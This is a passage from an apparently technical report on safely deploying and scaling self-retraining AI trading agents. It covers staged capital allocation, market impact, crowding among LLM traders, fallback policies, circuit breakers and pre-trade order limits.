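| Stage | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
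| Shadow trading | Late data, crashes, orders that break a limit | How positions build up; any trading cost | Live decisions match a backtest rerun on the same days |
| Paper account | Turnover, concentration, drawdowns | Market impact, rejected orders | All three stay within the range seen at the gate |
| Small real allocation | Actual fees, rejected and partly filled orders | Cost at full size | Broker and agent records agree; cost is low enough for the next step |
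| Full allocation | Cost at full size | Results in regimes that have not occurred | No final pass; capital shrinks if costs exceed the limit |

The last column omits profit because it takes too long to measure, about six years even for a policy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1. In a short trial, luck in timing alone can hide a policy's real performance. When Barton and colleagues ran identical setups on schedules 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other made $21.

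The clearest experiment on staging used simulated robots. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded a robot's software modules over six rounds. Installing each new version immediately gave 72.9% task success, but by the last round 60% of activations were unsafe. Staged release gave 67.4% success and no unsafe activations. Shadow running revealed 40% of regressions that isolated tests missed. Rollback worked in 79.8% of cases where a version drifted after activation.

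### What paper fills leave out

A paper trading account usually fills the whole order at the displayed price. A real buy order uses up the cheapest offers and fills the rest at higher prices, and other traders may raise their prices in response. Paper trading can't show these effects because simulated orders never remove offers from the market.

Simulated trading can leave out other costs too. Barton and colleagues ran a second fleet of agents that traded cryptocurrency contracts with borrowed money, mostly in simulation. The simulator filled orders with no slippage (the gap between the expected price and the actual one). It also ignored the regular payments that holders of these contracts make to each other, and closed out failing positions about twice as late as the real exchange would. The fleet lost $148,000 before fees and $217,000 after them, and slippage would have made the losses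 larger.

Real fees can also change what an agent does. In tests before their 21-day run with customers' money, Barton and colleagues found that the 2.3% fee was the main reason for 32.5% of decisions not to trade. Explaining the fee together with the tokens' typical daily price moves cut that share below 10%. The agents also misread a payout rule and sent 4,938 sell orders in three hours as one token crashed, although its holders were due compensation.

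In the live run, 99.9% of submitted transactions settled. That figure excludes orders that code rejected before submission because they were malformed or broke a rule. An operator judging whether a small allocation works should count every order the agent tried to place.

Running a paper-trading copy of the agent beside the real account helps measure fees and delays, because both start from the same decisions. But the comparison understates market impact, because the copy trades at live prices that the real order has already moved.

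### The square-root law

For large orders, the average impact follows a simple formula:

price impact = Y × σ × √(Q ÷ V)

Q is the size of the whole order before the trader splits it into smaller ones. V is the market's daily trading volume, σ is the daily volatility, and Y is a number around 1. As the trader works through the order, impact builds along the same curve, so the average cost per unit is two-thirds of the final impact.

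The strongest evidence for the square-root law comes from Sato and Kanazawa (2024), *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, which used records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over nearly eight years. The law predicts that impact grows as order size Q to the power of 0.5. Across 2,299 measurements on individual stocks, the average power was 0.489, and simulations suggested that the small shortfall came from the estimation method. For 1,293 individual traders, the average was 0.493.

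*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) tested Apple shares and also found more support for a square root than for a straight line or a logarithm. Its evidence is weaker than the Tokyo records because it had to reconstruct the large orders from anonymous data.

*On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth, 2026) points out that, under the square-root law, an order costs about the same whether it makes up 0.1% or 1% of trading while it runs. An agent therefore cannot avoid the cost by trading more slowly. The type of strategy makes little difference either. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) found that the law still holds after shuffling which trader placed which order, which suggests that impact comes from the mechanics of trading. If so, a worthless policy costs as much to trade as a skilled one.

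Bouchaud and colleagues write that the square-root law of market impact usually holds for orders up to about 10% of daily volume, and they consider its explanation unsettled. The law describes averages, so any single order can cost far more or less. For very small orders, impact may grow in proportion to size instead. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) found that impact clearly followed the square root of order size over a 10,000-fold range, but the results were noisy for orders below about five millionths of daily volume.

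### Why a small allocation does not reveal capacity

Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 1.5% and a daily trading volume of $100 million. A policy makes 20 basis points (0.20%) on each dollar it trades, before market impact. With Y = 1, the average cost is 100 basis points × √(Q ÷ V).

| Order | Share of daily volume | Cost (basis points) | Left after impact (basis points) | Expected profit |
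|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 0.09% | 3 | 17 | $153 |
| $900,000 | 0.9% | 9.5 | 10.5 | $946 |
| $1.78 million | 1.78% | 13.3 | 6.7 | $1,185 |
| $4 million | 4% | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| $9 million | 9% | 30 | −10 | −$9,000 |

An order 100 times larger costs ten times as much per unit to trade. That raises the cost from 3 basis points to 30, which exceeds the policy's edge of 20. The policy's capacity, the order size at which market impact cancels the edge, is $4 million. Profit peaks at four-ninths of that capacity.

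The operator cannot reliably work out the cost of large orders from the small ones. Prices also move for unrelated reasons while the agent trades. If those moves shift a typical fill by 30 basis points either way, it takes about 620 orders to show reliably that a cost of 3 basis points is above zero. Multiplying the small-order cost by ten to estimate the cost at the large size also turns an error of one basis point into an error of ten. The estimate will be too low if the small orders fall in the range where impact is proportional to size, because they then cost less than the square-root law implies.

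Published values of Y vary too much to give a single capacity estimate. In Sato and Kanazawa's data, the average was 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders. Capacity depends on the square of Y, so in the example it would be $5.6 million with the lower value and $1.8 million with the higher. Capacity also changes with the market, falling to a quarter if volatility doubles while volume stays the same.

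### Raising capital in steps

The square-root law does give a rule for the next increase. Suppose each order grows in line with the capital. If e is the edge before impact and c is the current cost per unit, making orders m times larger raises the cost to c × √m. Total profit is proportional to m × (e − c√m), which is highest when the cost is two-thirds of the edge. The operator should therefore increase the size only if

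c × √m ≤ ⅔ × e

The current cost has to be at most a third of the edge for a fourfold increase, and at most 47% of the edge for a doubling.

Each step has to last long enough to show that the cost is below this limit. With the same 5% error rate and 80% power as in the earlier formula for test length, the number of orders is

(2.487 × 30 ÷ (limit − true cost))²

where 30 is the effect of unrelated price moves on each order, in basis points. The table assumes five orders a day.

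| Order size | True cost | Proposed increase | Limit | Orders needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | 3.0 | Fourfold | 6.7 | 410 | 4 months |
| $360,000 | 6.0 | Fourfold | 6.7 | 12,500 | 10 years |
| $360,000 | 6.0 | Double | 9.4 | 470 | 4½ months |
| $720,000 | 8.5 | Double | 9.4 | 6,300 | 5 years |

The operator can reach $720,000 in under nine months and should stop there. At that size, the expected profit per order is already 70% of the maximum. Showing that another doubling is safe would take five more years, because the cost is so close to the limit.

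These times are too short if the orders are not independent. In Barton and colleagues' fleet of mostly paper-trading agents, positions opened on the same day shared the same market moves, and treating them as independent made the margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. An error of the same size here would mean the four-month step needs about two years. Subtracting the market's own move from each fill would remove some of the shared noise.

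The rule's edge of 20 basis points is also only an estimate from the gate, so the operator should use its lower confidence bound instead. If that bound were 10, the limit for the first fourfold increase would be 3.3, and a cost of 3 would be very hard to distinguish from it.

A self-retraining agent can reuse cost measurements from one candidate for the next if both trade the same shares in similar sizes, because market impact depends little on the strategy. Evidence about a candidate's edge applies only to that candidate.

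### Training on prices the agent has moved

Large orders affect the data from which the agent learns. Suppose the agent buys $9 million of the example share whenever the company reports good news. Its buying raises the price by about 45 basis points by the end of the order. The records then show an unusually large rise after good news, so the retrained agent buys even more. But the price impact tends to fade after the buying stops, and the agent cannot sell at the higher price without pushing it down.

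The same error can affect the gate, because a backtest over those days fills the candidate's orders at prices the incumbent helped create. A candidate that copies the incumbent therefore looks better than it is. At $90,000 the problem hardly matters, because the final impact is 4.5 basis points and the price normally moves about 150 basis points in a day.

One remedy is to remove the training and test examples that overlap with the agent's own large orders. Another is to subtract the orders' estimated impact from the recorded prices, but this is less precise because nobody can observe what the prices would have been without the orders.

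Other agents also retrain on the changed prices. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) studies this in a simulated market. Each investor receives a private clue about an asset's value. Of the investors, 55% also use a small or large neural network to analyse public data, including past prices. The rest rely on their own clue and the current price. In each update, the models stay fixed while they trade, then all retrain on the prices their trades produced.

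Shimao ran nine versions of this market for 12 updates, with none, half or all of the first group using the larger network. When all of them used it, final prices revealed investors' private information about 8% less precisely than when none did. Some of the loss came from investors who had not upgraded. In a separate comparison over six updates, the upgrade by itself reduced precision by 6.75%, and retraining by the other group alone reduced it by another 3%.

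The policies kept changing even though the market as a whole looked almost stable, with an average change in precision of about 0.4% between the sixth and twelfth updates. None of the nine runs passed Shimao's test for settling, which required changes below 0.5% in each of the last three updates, both in precision and in how strongly investors responded to their clues. Where half of the group had upgraded, the holdings that the neural networks chose were still changing by 4% to 5% late in the run.

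Three further runs reused the same random shocks in every update, and all three passed, so the continuing changes depended at least partly on the fresh random data. Shimao cautions that this does not prove that the nine runs would never settle, or that the other three had reached a true equilibrium. The study is also a simulation with only three starting points. Still, an agent that retrains every trading night makes 12 updates in under three weeks, and its operator could not conclude from a steady market average that the policies on the other side of its trades had stopped changing.

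### When many agents pass the same test

In the same simulated market, the benefit of upgrading to the larger network fell by 44% as the rest of the group adopted it. A candidate that passes its test while few others use the same idea can lose much of its edge once they do.

Crowding, in which many agents hold similar positions, also raises trading costs. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2018), in *Co-impact*, studied large orders by US institutions and found that prices respond mainly to the net total of all orders under way (purchases minus sales). *Order flow and price formation* (2021) suggests that similar strategies are probably the main reason institutions trade in the same direction at the same time.

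Suppose 100 agents each pass a test with the $90,000 order in the example. An agent buying alone would pay 3 basis points. If all 100 buy on the same day, their orders total $9 million and each pays about 30 basis points, so they all lose money. Their paper accounts would show no impact. A small real allocation would show the higher cost only if the other agents were already trading real money.

Losses can coincide in the same way. If each agent has a 5% chance of a bad month and the agents are independent, the chance that 20 or more of the 100 have one in the same month is below one in a million. If they all hold the same shares, there is a 5% chance that all 100 have a bad month together. Each agent's record looks the same in both cases, so testing the agents separately cannot distinguish the two. Simultaneous losses lead to simultaneous sales, as in the forced selling of August 2007. *Agentic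 Trading* describes simultaneous stop-loss sales by agents with similar models as a plausible risk that researchers have not demonstrated.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how similarly LLMs trade. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. For N models whose remaining responses have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the group's average is

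(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Adding more models shrinks the first term but not the second. In the data, the second term was 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, so even an unlimited number of such models would only about halve the variance. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but sharing a developer made no clear difference.

Similarity among trading agents is not always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, adding LLM traders brought prices closer to the true value when their information was accurate. When every agent read the same false commentary that the asset was overvalued, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

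Agents also make similar trades when using live prices. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 agents paper accounts for seven trading days in October 2026. All 50 that ran on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in TSMC, including the ten that could not communicate with any other agent. Five of those ten bought at the same price in the same second. Across all four models, groups that could communicate were more likely to sell the same stock at around the same time. Between 40% and 91% of their sales came within 30 minutes of another group member's sale of the same stock, compared with 14% to 53% in groups that could not communicate.

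Barton and colleagues found that the overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47% on average during the 21-day run with real money. All the accounts used the same model, and there were only 12 tokens to choose from. The event also eliminated the weakest token from time to time, which would raise the overlap even if the agents ignored each other.

But agents can differ widely. In Fayaz and colleagues' study, those running on GPT-6.1 Sol kept 82% of their money in an S&P 500 fund, while those on DeepSeek V4 Pro kept less than 1%. Members of one Grok 4.6 group could read each other's notes but still held few shares in common, partly because several avoided stocks they considered crowded. That group had the highest return, though seven days is too short a period to prove much. In Barton and colleagues' run, 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods with both buying and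 selling, so some of the agents' orders offset each other.

Whether agents copy each other may depend on their instructions. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hansen and Lee gave LLMs a herding test originally run on finance professionals. The LLMs followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. When instructed to maximise profit, however, the LLMs began to follow the crowd when that was profitable. A gate that promotes the most profitable candidates may select for the same behaviour.

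Detecting crowding, where many agents trade on the same signal, requires data on more than one agent. An operator that runs several agents can add up their positions before giving them more capital, and a broker can do the same across its customers. Someone with a single agent can only watch for trading costs that rise while order size, volatility and volume stay the same, and leave a margin for the agents they cannot see. If nine other agents trade on the same signal, the $4 million capacity in the example, split equally, is $400,000 each.

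## The fallback policy and when to switch to it

Once a policy directs full capital, it can fail because its margin for crowding was too small or for many other reasons. Premise 6 is that the fallback policy then takes over in time and loses less than the failing policy would have. Neither paper-trading account tested this, because AllPath's circuit breaker never tripped and STEWARD's never had to sell the portfolio. The evidence comes from control engineering, simulations, and hedge funds that lost money in August 2007.

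### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add or delete items, checks that the result is in order, and sets a timer. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list.

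A flight controller is harder to check, because nobody can tell in advance whether a steering command is right. But a computer can check whether the command would keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler controller can handle. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits where the secondary one could keep it stable. Trades are more like steering commands than sorted lists, since nobody knows beforehand whether a purchase is good.

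*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) defines the switching rule formally. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety condition. It is recoverable if the simple controller could take over from it and keep every later state admissible. Before each step, a decision module works out which states the system could reach if the complex controller acted for one more step and the simple controller acted from then on. If any of those states is inadmissible, the simple controller takes over immediately. Under this rule, a system that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one.

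*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only needs a verified way to keep or restore safety. It doesn't have to do everything the complex controller does, so a trading fallback doesn't need to make money.

The fallback policy needs to be ready before the main agent fails. In the design Abdi and colleagues describe, the simple controller runs first in every cycle and puts its command in place, and the complex controller's command replaces it only after passing the check. If the complex controller crashes, the safe command is already there. A trading system can similarly leave a stop order with the broker, so that the order stays in force if the agent's computer fails.

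### Why markets break the recoverability condition

Suppose an account must never fall below a floor, and the fallback sells everything. The account is recoverable if

account value − position × (largest price fall before the next check + extra loss while selling) ≥ floor

With $100,000 in the account and a floor of $90,000, the largest permitted position is $10,000 divided by the worst loss per dollar.

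| Account value | Largest position if the worst loss is 3% | If the worst loss is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $333,000 | $50,000 |
| $95,000 | $167,000 | $25,000 |
| $92,000 | $67,000 | $10,000 |

The assumed worst loss determines how much an operator can borrow. With a $100,000 account, an operator who assumes 3% could borrow $200,000 and hold $300,000 of shares. With that threefold leverage, an 8% overnight fall in the shares would reduce the account by 24% before any switch to the fallback policy could take effect. The account would open at $76,000, well below its floor.

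In control engineering, physical limits such as an aircraft's maximum speed determine the worst case. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of setting the safety margin from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the length of a time step. A share price has no maximum rate of change, because it can open 8% lower without trading at any price in between.

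The extra loss while selling also has no fixed limit, because it depends on who is buying. *Deleveraging, short sale constraints and market crash* (2015) is a theoretical study of investors who hold a risky asset with borrowed money. In its model, when these investors have to sell, the price can drop to a much lower level before their sales begin.

A lender can also demand cash, which forces a sale that came from neither the policy nor the fallback. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a forced sale by the fund Situational Awareness, whose holdings were concentrated in widely owned companies that supplied chips, memory, data centres and power. According to that account, the fund's brokers had provided fourfold leverage, at which a 25% fall in the holdings wipes out the investors' capital.

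*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the simple controller in advance and checks its behaviour while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16 aircraft from colliding, even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. A trading version could simulate each order followed by the fallback's sales, and block the order if the account might end below the floor. But the simulation would still have to assume a worst case for prices.

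The cap on shares described earlier needs no forecast, because it allows for every share becoming worthless. With a $90,000 floor, it would let a $100,000 account hold only $10,000 of shares. Holding more requires an assumption about how far prices can fall before the fallback finishes selling.

### Five fallbacks

Operators can choose among several fallbacks, each of which is safe in a different sense.

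| Fallback | What "safe" means | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Last good policy | Its behaviour is familiar | The market has changed, and the old policy loses too |
| Index portfolio | It does no worse than the market | The whole market falls, as in 2007–2009 |
| Hedged book (shares bought and shares sold short in equal amounts) | Market-wide moves cancel out | Similar funds close the same positions together |
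| No new trades | The agent cannot add to its mistakes | The shares it already holds keep falling |
| All cash | Later price moves cannot hurt the account | It sells at a low price and misses the recovery |

The last good policy is the weakest fallback after the market changes. If the new policy is a small edit of the old one, their returns may have a correlation of 0.99, and the old one would have lost nearly as much. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about robots, where an old version may work less well if the environment has changed since it was trained.

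To compare the others, suppose the breaker trips when an account is worth $90,000, all of it in chip shares. The hedged book keeps the shares and sells short $90,000 of an index fund. The table shows the account a month later in three scenarios, before trading costs.

| Fallback | Chips −20%, index −10% | Chips +15%, index +8% | Chips −10%, index +3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new trades | $72,000 | $103,500 | $81,000 |
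| Index portfolio | $81,000 | $97,200 | $92,700 |
| Hedged book | $81,000 | $96,300 | $78,300 |
| All cash | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

Cash does best in the first scenario and worst in the second. The hedge helps when chip shares fall with the market but adds to the loss when they fall alone.

The right fallback also depends on why the switch happened. After a large loss, moving to cash at least limits further losses. If the price feed is broken, selling everything would mean trading on bad prices, so it is better to block new trades and leave existing stop-loss orders with the broker. If a new version places strange orders but has hardly traded yet, returning to the last good policy may be enough.

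### August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many funds that used computer models to manage hedged portfolios of US shares suffered unprecedented losses. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds had quickly closed their positions, probably to meet a lender's demand for cash or to reduce risk. Those trades hurt other funds with similar positions and put pressure on them to sell too.

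Suppose ten funds each have $100 million of capital, and each has bought $300 million of one group of shares and sold short $300 million of another. One fund closes its positions. Its sales push the first group down 1.5%, and its purchases push the second group up 1.5%. Each of the other nine funds loses $4.5 million on each group, or 9% of its capital in total. If one of them has an 8% loss limit, its fallback closes the same positions and moves prices again. If prices move by the same amount as before, the remaining eight have lost 18% of their capital, although no company has announced any news.

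The hedge does not protect against this, because both sides lose money at once. The market as a whole may hardly move, since the purchases offset the sales. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) notes that the 2007 episode left the market index largely unaffected.

*What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), a later version of the study, describes a small wave of selling from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a larger one from the opening on 6 August until 1 p.m. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell also withdrew capital, so buyers were scarcest when the funds needed them. Khandani and Lo (2011) inferred this withdrawal partly from a simulated market-making strategy that lost heavily that week but made money before and after it. The funds did lose money, but the explanation is based on simulated portfolios rather than records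 of who sold.

If forced selling caused the price moves, they could reverse once the selling ended, and a fund that had already gone to cash would miss the reversal.

Hedged portfolios also lost money in 2020, for a different reason. According to *Quant Bust 2020* (2020), investors without short positions sold large amounts of index funds and futures. These sales disrupted the usual relationships between share prices, which hedged strategies rely on. Hedged funds then closed positions too, which made the disruption worse.

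AI agents that share a fallback could set off a chain of selling. If 100 agents hold the same shares and all switch to cash at a 10% drawdown, the first to sell lowers the price and brings the others closer to their limits.

### Old software and the old portfolio

Rolling back a policy restores the software but leaves the portfolio holding whatever the bad policy bought. Similarly, when MOSS, the self-rewriting agent that Cai and colleagues built, swaps versions, the program changes but the user's sessions, memory, credentials and settings stay in separate storage. This is useful for an office assistant because users don't lose their work.

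Keeping a trading agent's positions and notes after a rollback can cause trouble. Suppose version 11 of a policy never holds more than 10% of the account in one share, and version 12 buys 40%. After a rollback, version 11 has to manage a position unlike any in its tests. It may sell three-quarters of the position at once, or do nothing because its limit applies only to new purchases. If it reads the agent's notes, those include the ones version 12 wrote. The operator therefore needs to test the fallback policy on portfolios it would never build.

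Restarting has a similar problem because it can send the same order twice. Abdi and colleagues assume that running a task a second time does no harm. This is reasonable for a command such as "set the valve to 30%", but an order to sell 100 shares sells 200 if it is sent twice. A fallback should instead aim for a target, such as holding zero shares, and check the account and its open orders before each trade. Restoring old software can also do harm, as at Knight Capital in 2012, where it made the losses worse.

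### Copying the baseline where data are few

A system can also fall back on a simpler policy for some decisions only. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, train a new policy from a fixed set of past decisions made under a known baseline policy. The new policy can depart from the baseline only where the data contain enough examples:

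new policy's probability of action a in state x = baseline's probability, if N(x, a) < N_min

N(x, a) is the number of times action a occurs in state x in the data, and N_min is a threshold the operator sets. Among all other actions, the algorithm looks for whichever earns the most.

Suppose the states are types of market day and the threshold is 20 recorded days. An agent with 400 calm, rising days in its records can learn its own rule for such days. If it has only six turbulent, falling days, it has to copy the baseline policy on days of that type, which might mean holding cash. Unlike a circuit breaker, this protection applies before any loss occurs.

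Laroche and colleagues tested the method on a small grid puzzle, random artificial problems and a simulated helicopter, but not on trading. In the grid puzzle, ordinary learning sometimes produced very bad policies because it relied on actions it had seen only once or twice. The new method avoided this almost entirely. In the helicopter task, ordinary learning did worse than the baseline on average, while the new method did better on average with any threshold of at least 1. With a threshold of at least 8, it also did better in the worst tenth of runs. The new method was too cautious when the baseline was poor and data were scarce.

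They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

4V ÷ (1 − γ) × √(2 ÷ N_min × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S ÷ δ)) − estimated gain

V is the largest possible total reward, γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The grid puzzle has 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum reward of 1. The best possible policy beats the baseline by 0.2. Even if the new policy's estimated gain were that large, guaranteeing at 95% confidence that it is no worse than the baseline would take a threshold of about 8 million. The experiments mostly used thresholds of 5 to 20, so the practical case for the method rests on its results in those experiments rather than on the proof.

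No two market days are identical, so applying the method to markets means counting similar states. For the helicopter, Laroche and colleagues gave each past example with the same action a weight of 1 minus its distance from the current state, or zero if the distance was above 1. Suppose four past days are at distances of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 from today. Their weights add up to 1.4. If the agent changes the scale so that every distance is halved, the weights of the same four days add up to 2.5. The scale therefore belongs in the invariant core, like the cut-offs for regime labels.

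The choice of measurements used to compare days also affects when the agent falls back. With too many measurements, no two days look alike and the agent always copies the baseline, but a calm day before a crash looks like any other calm day if there are too few. Counting separate episodes is more cautious than counting similar days, since 20 similar days may all belong to one crisis.

Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the all-or-nothing threshold with a limit on the size of the departure:

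sum over all actions of (uncertainty of the action × change in its probability) ≤ ε

Suppose the baseline buys half the time and otherwise waits, both actions have an uncertainty of 0.5, and ε is 0.1. The new policy can then buy between 40% and 60% of the time. With 25 times as much data, the uncertainty falls to 0.1 and the new policy can buy anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. In simulated tasks, this version earned more than the original and was safer, though its general proof needs an extra assumption about how uncertainty spreads from one state to the next.

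Both methods assume that the baseline is acceptable in unfamiliar states. If the baseline always holds an index fund, an agent that copies it will hold the fund through a crash.

### False alarms and delay

A circuit breaker tests whether the policy has stopped working. It can trip on a good policy that has been unlucky, or take too long to trip on a bad one. For example, at an annual volatility of 10%, a policy with a Sharpe ratio of −1 has an expected loss of 10% a year, ignoring interest, which good luck can hide for months.

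If returns are normally distributed and independent, and the account starts at its peak, the average time in years until a drawdown limit trips is

L ÷ m − σ² ÷ (2m²) × (1 − e^(−2mL ÷ σ²))

where L is the limit, m is the expected loss per year (negative for a profitable policy) and σ is the annual volatility. The table gives the results at 10% volatility.

| Drawdown limit | Sharpe ratio −1 | Sharpe ratio 0 | Sharpe ratio 1 |
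|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 months | 3 months | 4.3 months |
| 10% | 6.8 months | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| 15% | 1 year | 2.3 years | 8 years |
| 20% | 1.5 years | 4 years | 25 years |

A 5% limit stops a bad policy in about two months, but it also stops a good one about every four months. A 20% limit almost never stops a good policy, but it takes a year and a half to stop a bad one. If an operator uses a 10% limit, and one in five policies has a ratio of −1 while the rest have a ratio of 1, about half of all stops over time will be false alarms.

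A cleverer rule based on the same returns would not do much better than a drawdown limit. Under these assumptions, a drawdown limit is equivalent to using CUSUM, a standard test for detecting a change, to detect a fall in the Sharpe ratio from 1 to −1. Statisticians have proved that no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same rate of false alarms.

Faster detection therefore needs other information, such as the returns of the previous policy if it keeps running in a shadow account. The earlier example compared policies with Sharpe ratios of 0.62 and 0.40 and a correlation of 0.99. Suppose a gate promotes the worse one by mistake. At 10% volatility, it earns 2.2 percentage points a year less than its predecessor, and the gap between their returns has a volatility of only 1.4%. A breaker that trips when the new policy falls 1.4% behind would take about five months on average.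 If the new policy were better by the same amount, the breaker would take nearly four years on average to trip. This comparison can't detect a market change that hurts both policies equally.

An operator also has to measure how much useful trading the breaker prevents. Qin and colleagues built a safety layer for simulated robots that removed 98% to 100% of rule violations on five of six tasks, but mostly by cancelling the robots' movements. The robots completed no tasks while it was on, partly because a forbidden zone was in the middle of the arm's workspace. Similarly, a breaker that blocked every trade would look perfect if it were judged only by the losses it prevents. Before using a breaker, the operator can run it on the record of a policy that did well and count how often it would have stopped that policy.

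### When to resume trading

In control systems, the complex controller gets control back once the system has recovered, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes. An aircraft can return to level flight under its simple controller, but an account held in cash grows only through interest. A rule that waits for the drawdown to shrink to 5% could therefore keep the agent out of the market for years.

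A price-based rule can cause repeated switching. Suppose a share peaked at $100 and now swings between $88 and $94. The breaker sells at $90, 10% below the peak, and the agent buys back at $92.40, 5% above the low. Each round trip loses 2.6%, so five of them lose about 12% before fees, even though the share ends at the price where it started. A wider gap between the two levels and a minimum waiting time would make such round trips rarer, but the agent would also return to the market later.

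The operator also has to decide whether to reset the account's peak value when the agent resumes trading. If the peak stays at $100,000, an agent that resumes with $90,000 trips the breaker again at its first loss. If the peak resets to $90,000, the agent can lose another 10%, and three trips add up to a loss of about 27%. A second limit that never resets, such as 20% below the account's all-time high, stops the agent before repeated resets let losses grow that large.

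A suspended policy can keep running in a shadow account, but distinguishing a Sharpe ratio of 1 from one of −1 takes about a year and a half at the error rates used earlier. So it is better to treat reinstatement as a new promotion, with the gate's tests, a small initial allocation, and a person's approval after a second trip. Waiting may cost little, because if half of all trips are false alarms, as in the example above, the gains missed by suspending good policies and the losses avoided by suspending bad ones cancel out on average.

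### A gate before release or a rollback afterwards

In an April 2026 study, Qin and colleagues compared a gate with a rollback on a simulated two-armed robot that had to fit a peg into a hole. The robot retrained its skills over 13 rounds, and in three of them the researchers replaced the new version with a deliberately damaged one. Each method faced 12 damaged versions over four runs.

| Method | Damaged versions caught | Average loss of reward when one arrived |
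|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 14.5% |
| Gate before release | 12 of 12 | None |
| Rollback after release | 9 of 12 | 17.6% |

The gate tested each candidate and the incumbent on 30 fresh attempts, and accepted the candidate if its average reward was no more than 10% lower than the incumbent's. It rejected every damaged version, but this was almost guaranteed because the researchers had chosen damage large enough to fail the test. It also rejected 22.5% of the undamaged versions, although some of those may really have been worse.

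Rollback restored the previous version when reward fell more than 15% below its recent level. It never did so without cause, but it could act only after the loss had occurred. All three misses came in one run, with measured losses of 6.0%, 9.5% and 13.4%. In a separate test with damage up to 40% as strong, rollback never triggered because every loss stayed below 15%.

Without any protection, the robot usually got back to its earlier level after about one more round of training. Each of its attempts starts afresh, so a failure doesn't make the next attempt harder, but a trading account carries its losses forward. After losing 14.5% of its capital, the account needs a 17% gain to recover, which takes about two years at 8% a year. Rolling back the policy can stop further losses of the same kind, but it doesn't recover the money already lost.

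This makes the gate more important in trading than in robotics, but it is also weaker. The robot's gate could run 30 fresh attempts at any time, while a trading gate has to wait for new market data. Some bad policies will therefore reach the market, and a small first allocation limits their damage more reliably than a rollback does. If a new policy controls 1% of the capital and loses 14.5% of that share, the account loses less than 0.15%.

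## Order limits and operational faults

An account can lose money even when its policy is sound, because the orders that reach the broker may differ from the ones the policy produced. Premise 7 is that the software, data and broker behave as the tests assumed. A gate cannot establish this, because it tests the policy's decisions on recorded data, once, before release. An order limit is a rule in code that checks every order just before it is sent, however good or bad the policy is, and blocks any that is too large, too far from the market price or otherwise out of bounds.

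### Six controls around one purchase

Suppose a policy that has passed every test allocates 5% of a $100,000 account to a stock priced at $100 per share. The correct order is for 50 shares and costs $5,000. Each row of the table shows a different fault that occurs between the policy's decision and the broker.

| Control | Setting | Fault | What the control stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order size | At most $10,000 per order | Code reads "5" as five times the account instead of 5% | A $500,000 purchase |
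| Price | Within 5% of the last trade | A bad price feed shows $1,000, and the code offers that for five shares | An offer at ten times the market price |
| Duplicate check | No second order for the same share, direction and quantity within ten minutes | The broker's confirmation gets lost, so the code sends the order again | The second 50 shares |
| Position | At most $20,000 in one share, counting unfilled orders | The record of holdings is stuck at zero, so the policy buys again every hour | The fifth purchase |
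| Daily loss | No purchases after a $2,000 loss | Prices arrive late, and each purchase and later sale loses $100 | Any purchase after 20 such round trips |
| Kill switch | A person or outside program cancels all open orders and blocks new ones | The agent's computer freezes with ten orders waiting at the broker | All ten orders |

An operator needs all six controls, because most of these faults would get past all but one of them. The offer of $1,000 per share for five shares totals $5,000, which is within the size limit, and the hourly purchases are too far apart for the duplicate check to catch. The price limit also needs its own source of prices. If it used the same bad feed as the policy, an offer of $1,000 would look normal.

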